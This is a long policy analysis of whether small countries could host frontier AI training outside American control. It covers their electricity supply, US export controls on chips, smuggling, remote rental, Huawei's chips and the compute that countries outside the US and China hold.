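Opposition to data centres in rich countries gives companies a reason to build elsewhere. Brookings reports that several American states are considering moratoria on new data centres with support from both parties, that some counties already have them, and that some governors want to tax data centres' electricity use. OpenAI appears to take this opposition seriously, since it promised to change the way it builds only days after the November midterm elections (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*).

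But Brookings also says the United States still connects new sites to power faster than almost anywhere else. Many of the small rich countries that might take the overflow have the same trouble with permits and grids. Denmark has put data centres at the back of its connection queue, according to Datacenter Forum. Blöchliger finds that a new power plant in Iceland can need around 20 permits from a dozen agencies, which tend to wait for one another. A company looking for quick power would also have no particular reason to choose a country that shelters it from AI rules. At most, a site built there for the electricity would make a later move cheaper.

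In a small country, a single gigawatt data centre can change the whole electricity system. Iceland's power companies already limit deliveries to industry when supplies run short, causing losses of about 0.5% of GDP a year. Iceland Monitor's *Landsvirkjun seeks temporary Power Plant permit* (2025) reports that the most important new plant in preparation, Hvammsvirkjun, will add 740 gigawatt-hours a year from 2030 at the earliest. A gigawatt data centre would need the output of twelve such plants. Recent data-centre contracts are far smaller. Landsvirkjun (2025) agreed to supply up to 12 MW to one operator in the north, and Landsvirkjun (2026) added 12 MW for Borealis.

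Iceland could free up power by diverting it from its three aluminium smelters, which use more than a gigawatt, well over half of the country's electricity. An AI company could easily outbid them. Norway's power-intensive industries paid an average of 42 øre per kilowatt-hour in 2025, before taxes and grid charges, or about 4 US cents. At that price, a gigawatt costs roughly $350 million a year, less than 1% of the cost of building the site, so paying double would barely matter. Icelandic power companies set a modest precedent in 2024, when they let their contracts with cryptocurrency miners lapse and turned to AI and fish farming instead. Closing a smelter would be a much bigger step, because it would eliminate jobs, break long contracts and make the country dependent on a single customer that might leave when its chips grew old.

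### Which countries pass

Nearly all of these countries could supply 50 MW. The UAE could do so easily, as could Qatar, Paraguay, Singapore, Ireland and New Zealand, if their governments gave the project priority. In Norway, a company would do best to take over a building that already has a grid connection. Iceland would have to combine several contracts of the size it now signs, or drop an existing customer. Albania and Luxembourg could rely on imports, as could Bhutan, though it would depend on India every winter.

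The UAE could host a gigawatt of AI computing, and Qatar very probably could too, but both are within range of Iranian drones. Norway has enough energy but lacks free grid capacity, which a determined government could fix in some years. Paraguay could probably host a gigawatt for now by selling less electricity to Brazil. Singapore would need more imported gas and much of its scarce land, while Ireland and New Zealand would have to build new power plants equal to a fifth or more of their present electricity supply. Iceland could do it only by giving up aluminium smelting. Albania, Bhutan and Luxembourg could not host a gigawatt.

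A gigawatt may not be enough for long. If the ten-month doubling that Epoch AI found continues, the largest site will reach about 5 GW of IT power by mid-2028. At full load, its computing equipment alone would use as much electricity in a year as New Zealand now generates. Of the countries in the table, only the UAE has announced a campus on that scale. Zanon (2026) estimates in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand.

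## How far do American export controls reach over chips in other countries?

The United States can stop almost any country from buying large numbers of new AI chips, even if the chips ship from Taiwan and never enter American territory. So far it has used this power mainly against China. As of December 2026, most of the small countries that could supply enough electricity for a frontier-sized training run can still buy the chips without a US licence.

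### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its accelerators in California, with design software from a few mostly American suppliers such as Synopsys and Cadence, but has no chip factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, prints the circuits onto silicon, and does the same for nearly all of Nvidia's rivals, including Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength, to print the finest features. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of these machines, and it makes their light sources in San Diego. Many of TSMC's other tools come from three American firms: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

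An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of it, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest. TSMC or a specialist packaging company joins the memory to the processor. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the finished chips into servers.

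No small state could build such a supply chain soon enough to matter. The main alternative is Huawei, which would make a haven dependent on Beijing instead.

### How American law follows a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American rules on trade in goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The EAR cover chips exported from the United States and, through the foreign direct product rule, can also cover chips made in Taiwan. Under that rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Practically every advanced accelerator meets this test.

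BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, of January 2025, extended the rule for AI chips to those "destined to any location worldwide". BIS abolished most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept this part, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most chips are subject to the EAR without needing a licence, but BIS can start to require one at any time by changing its lists of countries, customers or uses.

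Suppose a Norwegian company orders Nvidia servers from a factory in Taiwan. Under the EAR, the delivery is a reexport, meaning a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the company later sells the servers to another buyer in Norway, or puts them to a different use there, that is an in-country transfer. American law can apply to the transfer even though the seller, the buyer and the chips are all in Norway.

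Foreign firms generally obey the controls because they need American software, machines and customers. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, then its second-largest customer, and ended deliveries that September.

However, the EAR long left a gap for remote access to chips. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company the use of chips that nobody could ship to China without a licence.

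### From the 2023 rules to the guidance of May 2026

BIS first restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022, mainly to China. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) extended the restrictions to more types of chip and some 40 more countries. From 17 November 2023, sellers also needed a licence to ship the chips to any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5). That group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

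In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into three tiers. It would have placed few limits on eighteen close allies, including Norway, Ireland and New Zealand, blocked exports to China and other arms-embargoed countries, and set quotas for everyone else, including Iceland, Luxembourg, Singapore and the UAE.

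BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of chip speed. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The standard quota was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. That would have covered the 32,500 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, but not the 325,000 needed for a run ten times as large. Some data-centre operators could have obtained more by accepting security conditions.

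The Diffusion Rule is the closest the United States has come to a system that would limit AI havens in general. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), attacked it as a worldwide licensing regime for mainstream products, regardless of their intended use, and warned that it could undermine American leadership. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

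This left exporters unsure which of the older requirements still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had absorbed some of them. BIS answered part of the question in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026). The headquarters test from 2023 remained in force, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Norway still needed a licence.

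### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS published its replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Johnson reports that BIS skipped the usual advance public comment period, citing its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests the White House wanted it quickly.

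The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts where chips may go and whom they may serve. It restores the licence requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which BIS defines by national security concerns, missile technology concerns and arms embargoes. It also extends the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the sellers report the deliveries. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

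The restriction on customers applies in every country. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies from D:5 or Macau. BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

BIS also tried to prevent several obvious ways around the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to the combined computing power of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between buildings. Resellers also can't rely on the usual allowance for foreign products with only a little American content. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips, its operator needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original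 sale. Operators that already had such customers must get one by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

The rule controls the chips and not the rental service, so it doesn't fully overturn the old opinions on cloud computing. Wiley describes the rule as substantially narrowing the exemption.

The November rule also affects anyone who wants to design their own accelerator and have a foreign factory make it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for chip factories and packaging companies. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, for instance because BIS has approved the designer or the packaging company. The November rule removes some of these options for designers in countries where a licence is required. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩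 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports worries in South Korea that Samsung's chip factories and local packaging firms will lose business as a result.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

At 15,800 TPP each, about 760 H100s reach the threshold and would draw about 1.1 megawatts of IT power. Nvidia's newer GB200 systems reach it with about 300 chips, which fit into slightly more than four cabinets.

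Such a cluster is far too small for frontier training. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need about ten and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP, or a little over five with 8-bit numbers. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need 43 times as many chips.

The threshold still allows useful work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model, one of the best open-weight models of its day, had taken 2.8 million chip-hours to train on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. A cluster of 760 such chips could have done that in about five months.

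The threshold counts only computing for customers from D:5 countries and Macau, so an American, French or Norwegian laboratory could use a million H100s in Norway without coming under this part of the rule.

### Which havens need a licence

Group D:4 has long included the UAE and Qatar, the two small countries with the best prospects of powering a gigawatt site. Singapore is one of the five additions. The previous section examined the electricity supply of eight other countries, none of which is in either category.

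| Host country | Chips for a local company | Chips for a US-headquartered company | Serving Chinese customers above 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, Qatar | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Singapore | Licence | No licence, but the seller must report | Licence |
| Norway, Iceland, Ireland, Luxembourg, Albania, New Zealand, Paraguay, Bhutan | No licence | No licence | Licence |

Companies can still buy chips when a licence is required. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, well over twice what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. But when a company has to apply, American officials can set conditions and learn how many chips are going where. In Norway or Paraguay they would have to find that out in other ways.

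Because of the exclusion for American companies, a laboratory with its headquarters in California can send chips to its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, even if it wants to do work there that an American state restricts. It would lose the exclusion if it moved its headquarters to Singapore to escape American law more completely. If it moved to Norway instead, its chip purchases would need no licence under the present rule.

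Norway and Paraguay are therefore the most interesting cases. Both might find a gigawatt of power, and neither needs a licence for the chips. Norway is a NATO member and would presumably be reluctant to defy Washington over something this important. Paraguay has less at stake militarily, but would have to attract tens of billions of dollars from investors who know that the supply of chips could end at any time.

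### What Washington could do after delivery

Suppose Paraguay lawfully imports 32,500 H100s and then hosts a developer that ignores an American safety rule. The developer probably breaks no export rule unless it serves customers from D:5 or Macau, or violates one of the older controls on military and weapons uses. If it does neither, Washington would have to take some new step to stop it.

The quickest option is for BIS to send a company a letter saying that a particular product, destination or customer now needs a licence, with immediate effect. BIS used such a letter to stop Nvidia's sales of the A100 and H100 to China in August 2022, weeks before it published any general rule. The Secretary of Commerce could also add Paraguay to the five new countries, although the stated reason for that list is diversion, not safety.

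BIS could also put the data centre's operator on the Entity List, its register of foreign companies that need special permission to receive American goods. A listing can cover every item subject to the EAR, so the operator would have trouble buying servers, network switches and spare parts as well as accelerators. Listed companies generally can't use the EAR's licence exception for replacement parts. BIS has restricted that exception before, and BIS (2024) clarified how it applies to companies from Country Group D:5 and Macau.

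A lack of spares would weaken the cluster slowly. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run roughly 200 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 8% of its chips in a year at that rate. A host with the same losses and no replacements would still have more than three quarters of its chips after three years. It could repair servers with parts from broken ones, though a shortage of less durable components, such as network equipment or cooling pumps, might stop the cluster sooner.

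Cutting off software would probably hurt even less at first. The operator would lose Nvidia's technical support and security updates, but could keep using the software it already had. PyTorch, the most common programming tool for training models, is free for anyone to download.

Washington could also try to make continued use of the chips illegal. The November rule already requires a licence when a data centre takes on certain customers after the chips are delivered, and BIS could similarly require one for training above a given size without approved safeguards. Any company with business in the United States would then take a risk by repairing, financing or insuring the site. BIS hinted at this kind of power in its May 2026 guidance, when it told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing their chips, but only "until further notice".

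The chips would still work, however. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its products have no kill switch, so only the host government, a saboteur or a military attack could stop a determined operator with its own power supply.

Suppliers and lenders may act before the law requires it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. Nvidia has also warned its customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). A haven that had received 20,000 of the 100,000 chips it had paid for could easily fail to get the rest.

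Export controls would do more to stop a haven from remaining at the frontier than to stop it from training one dangerous model. Without new chips, a haven would fall far behind the largest sites within two years, but the Paraguayan site could complete four runs of 10^26 FLOP in its first year.

### A weapon against China, in American hands

These controls have a different purpose from AI safety. BIS justifies the November rule by the danger that companies from "countries of concern" will train models for weapons, espionage and disinformation. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as a way to protect America's lead in the AI race. The licence requirement does not depend on how dangerous a model is or what safeguards its developer uses.

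This objection is weaker than it may look. The hard legal work is already done, because the EAR cover the chips in every country and BIS can add a new destination or use within days. The 2018 act allows controls for foreign policy as well as national security reasons, and exempts them from most of the procedures that slow other federal rules. A safety-based control could use almost the same wording as the November rule, with a different list of forbidden activities.

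It's much less certain that an American government would want to write such a rule. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule after protests from industry and allies. In January 2026 it relaxed the controls on China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal for licences to export Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, with case-by-case review. Ten months later, the administration tightened the rules on remote access. A haven couldn't count on American tolerance in the long term, but it might reasonably hope for a gap of a year or two in the controls.

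Washington would also enforce the controls according to its own preferences. If a company left California to escape a state law that the federal government disliked, BIS would have little reason to block its chips. The European Union couldn't block them on its own. The Netherlands can refuse to license exports of ASML's machines, which affects what chip factories can make in future years, but it has no comparable control over a server shipped from Taiwan to Paraguay.

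The United States needs help from other governments too. The foreign direct product rule applies to TSMC and Samsung whether or not Taiwan and South Korea agree, but other countries hold the customs records, company registers and data centres. American inspectors can't enter a building in another country without permission. BIS seems aware of this, because in the November rule it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system and new chip licences. These threats would probably work on a small state that depends on American trade. They would work less well if many governments thought the safety rule was a pretext for keeping AI under American control and looked for ways to help the host.

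## Could a host get chips by smuggling, remote rental or Chinese supply?

If the United States stopped supplying chips to a haven, the haven could still try to buy smuggled ones, rent computing in another country or turn to China. Most of the evidence on these routes comes from Chinese developers, who have worked under American chip controls since October 2022. A small host would probably find the routes harder to use than they have, because it would lack China's enormous home market, chip industry and power to resist American pressure.

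### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have already moved enough chips for many frontier training runs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,500 H100-equivalents, so that is enough for about twenty such runs at once. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and even the low end would be enough for almost nine runs.

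The estimate combines two calculations. One adds up known cases of chips that left lawful supply chains, then adjusts for false accusations and undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000. The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but its range is 10% to 80%.

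Earlier estimates are similar but not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI took much of its grey-market method from CNAS too. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found listings that implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

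Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, the price implied by the largest prosecution, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

In that prosecution, the Justice Department accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI converts that sum to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, though prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China in the indictment. The other very large case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres, according to Bloomberg, held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. Epoch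 AI counts the missing chips as 111,000 H100-equivalents, but nobody has shown that they all reached China.

These two cases make up nearly 90% of the documented total. The other ten range from 2 to 10,000 H100-equivalents and total about 28,000, not quite enough for one 90-day run. A small host would need tens of thousands of compatible chips in one place, so it would depend on an operation as big as the two that drew the most attention from investigators. Money would be less of an obstacle. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so 32,500 H100-equivalents would cost between $0.9 billion and $1.2 billion. Investigators also tend to reconstruct a scheme after the chips have gone, because smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept.

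### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location verification could reveal a large diversion sooner. In one version, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Given the speed of signals in optical fibre, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is probably within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This is enough to tell whether a chip is in Norway or Paraguay, but not which building it is in.

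The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. It had not become law by 5 December 2026 but looked likely to. Lawmakers want to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval lawmakers needed on 3 December.

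The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, publicly called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the checks were feasible (relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

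The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so it might not apply until December 2027. Commerce can also choose the method, which could be timed signals or periodic audits. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill doesn't require audits to be unannounced.

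The act would do little to stop a haven that can still buy chips lawfully. It targets diversion to "destinations of concern", so a chip sold to Paraguay would pass every check if it stayed there, whatever model it was used to train. The act also seems to exempt chips delivered before the requirement starts, unless someone later exports or transfers them. It would matter more once Washington had banned chip sales to a haven, because the checks would then show that chips a dealer had bought for Norway were in the wrong country.

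### Rented chips in Southeast Asia and Japan

Chinese developers have shown that a company can do advanced training on chips in countries where it has hardly any staff. Until November 2026 they could lawfully rent Nvidia's best chips from Malaysian or Japanese companies. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. These chips have about the capacity of 37,500 H100s, slightly more than is needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run lasting 90 days. Much of Southeast Asia's computing capacity is under contract to Chinese customers for five to seven years.

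Some of this work may have broken the rules. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

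The rental market is big enough to supply a customer like this easily. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies bought about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and 2025, and that about 9 million of them are available for rent. A 90-day run would use 0.4% of the rentable chips. In late November 2026, a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, according to a price index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, the run would cost about $200 million.

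The November rule, which requires a licence to serve Chinese companies above a low threshold, threatens most of this business. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company releases a major model about every six months, and that each release could take a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. A rival, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

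Z.AI's delay is due partly to chips and partly to OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Z.AI has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a much smaller model, and says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If Moonshot's expectation is right, losing foreign chips would roughly halve its pace. Moonshot could still fall back on computing inside China, whereas a developer in a small haven might have no alternative.

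Malaysia's response suggests that host countries won't protect foreign companies renting chips there for long. The country had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, much of it dependent on Chinese demand. Yet the day before the rule took effect, the government announced that data centres had to comply with it, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Within a week it also advised them not to host or serve seven companies on an American blacklist, including Megaspeed (CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026)).

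American officials were slower to act. TechSpot notes that the abandoned Diffusion Rule would already have restricted such rentals. Even the new rule gives existing customers a 90-day grace period, which is long enough for a whole training run.

By late November, Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. A laboratory that had moved from the United States to a haven not under an arms embargo could rent the same chips.

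### Huawei's chips

Huawei makes enough chips for several frontier training runs at once, but far fewer than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, with the combined capacity of 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates Huawei's production at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, according to Hudson Institute. At 2.5 H100s per B300, that equals 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. Even the lower figure would be enough for four simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP.

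Many of these chips are poorly suited to training. The newest, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100. Half of the year's output is the 950PR, a version with slower memory that Huawei designed for the prompt-reading stage of inference. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably reach a smaller share of their peak speed. Training on Chinese chips still seems possible. The delivery and shopping company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

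Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much computing power its chips can provide together. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate how much power each building could handle, based on the number and type of cooling units. They then inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's sales over time. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were running, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

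Horinger is probably among the largest sites in China, but it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest American site. That is still plenty to train one model. At 20% to 40% of peak speed, Horinger could complete 10^26 FLOP in five to ten weeks.

A host would need more electricity and money for Ascend chips than for Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger site's IT power at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. Scaled down to 32,500 H100-equivalents, such a site would need 68 megawatts and cost $2.6 billion. The same run on Nvidia's GB200s would need 27 megawatts and $1 billion. With cooling and other overheads, the host's Ascend site would need nearly 90 megawatts.

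### Would China have chips to spare?

Huawei currently has few chips to sell abroad. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend production was far below domestic demand and that Huawei had no plans for a full expansion overseas, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Quoted prices for one version had risen 20% to 50% in two months. Huawei has explored markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reported in September that the wider rollout was on hold.

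The shortage may get worse before it improves. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese developers who lose access to the chips they rent abroad will presumably want more Ascends.

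China could still find chips for a host that mattered to it. A cluster for one 90-day run would take about 4% of Huawei's 2026 output on Epoch AI's estimate, or 8% to 21% on the Institute for Progress's. No known deal shows what China would ask for in return. Huawei's engineers would probably have to help run the site, because few people outside China know the hardware. The host would also depend on Huawei for spare parts. China might want access to the model or diplomatic support as well. China would have little reason to help if it had agreed to the safety rule the developer was trying to escape, or if it thought the model could threaten China.

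The host would also have to accept a conflict with Washington. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate American export controls. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans for a national AI system with 3,000 Ascend chips, and withdrew the statement a day later.

### How large a programme, and for how long?

The table lists a real case for each route as a guide to what a small host might obtain. The training times assume that Nvidia's chips run at 40% of peak speed and Huawei's at 25% to 40%.

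| Route | Guide to size | Time for 10^26 FLOP | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 10,000 H100-equivalents, the largest case after Supermicro and Megaspeed | About 10 months | Several years on the same chips, with few replacements |
| Rental | 37,500, Tencent's deal in Japan | About 11 weeks | Years while Washington tolerates it, then perhaps 90 days |
| Huawei | 19,000, the first building at Horinger | 5 to 8 months | As long as Beijing continues to supply parts |

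A determined host could therefore use any of these routes to train one model with the compute of a current frontier release, but none of the amounts in the table would support a leading laboratory's research. Rental has the most room to grow because millions of chips are already on the market, but a customer that needed hundreds of thousands would have to rely on large cloud companies, many of them American. Smuggled or Huawei chips would be harder for the US government to cut off once they were running.

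## How far have countries outside the United States and China got?

Several countries outside the United States and China host, or will soon host, enough chips to train a frontier model, but none has a frontier developer of its own. A country hosts chips if the data centre is on its territory, and has a developer if a company or institute there builds its own model, though the chips it uses may be elsewhere. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies with headquarters in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but finds only one position on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, it finds one position for the country's companies and four on its territory. Neither link, through headquarters or through territory, is enough to give the government control.

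### The Oxford census of cloud regions

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) maps where customers can rent AI chips from nine public cloud providers, which together have about 70% of the world market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). The data come from the providers' websites, which list the chips customers can rent in each region, a group of linked data centres near a named city.

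A census of cloud providers found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suited to training, and the other nine had only chips suited to inference. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier census by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, called these groups the Compute North and the Compute South. Most of the world belongs to a third group, the Compute Desert, where none of the providers rents out AI chips. Brazil is the only South American country outside it, and South Africa the only African one.

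A country in the Compute North can't necessarily train a frontier model. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* notes that the method records the types of chip in each region but not the quantity, so a region with a few hundred suitable chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. The census also leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers. In October 2023 the first census found no AI chips for rent in the UAE, a month after an Abu Dhabi institute released one of the best open-weight models of the time. In Switzerland it found only chips of a 2017 design, but a model with 70 billion parameters has since been trained on a Swiss public supercomputer.

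The census is more useful for showing who controls the chips. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions with accelerators, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Only 26 of these regions are in the United States, so American companies must run at least 61 in other countries. Hawkins and colleagues' strictest definition requires a country to have both data centres on its territory and domestic companies to operate them. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet it.

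Epoch AI later estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

Even 18% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 would be 3.6 million, enough for about 110 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP. But these chips are spread across many countries and many owners, often American ones, as Richardson and colleagues found. The largest sites are even more concentrated. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that even China has only three of the 60 or so largest.

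### Four host countries

The hosts below have all attracted large AI projects, on quite different terms.

| Project | Planned size | Owner of the site | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW, in a 5 GW campus | G42, an Emirati company | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | More than 6 GW over several sites | Humain, which belongs to the state's Public Investment Fund | Humain and American companies |
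| Firebird, Armenia | 50,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | Firebird, a company based in San Francisco | Mostly foreign customers |
| Stargate Norway | 520 MW | Nscale (British) and Aker (Norwegian) | American companies |

The Emirati project is the largest single site of the four. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the campus in May 2025 as the largest of its kind outside the United States. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported on 26 October 2026 that G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating that year but had given no exact date.

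*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes the first phase as a gigawatt with about 100,000 GB300 chips. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, those chips would draw only 200 megawatts, so the chip count seems to fit the opening section rather than the whole gigawatt. They would still be equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, enough for seven simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP.

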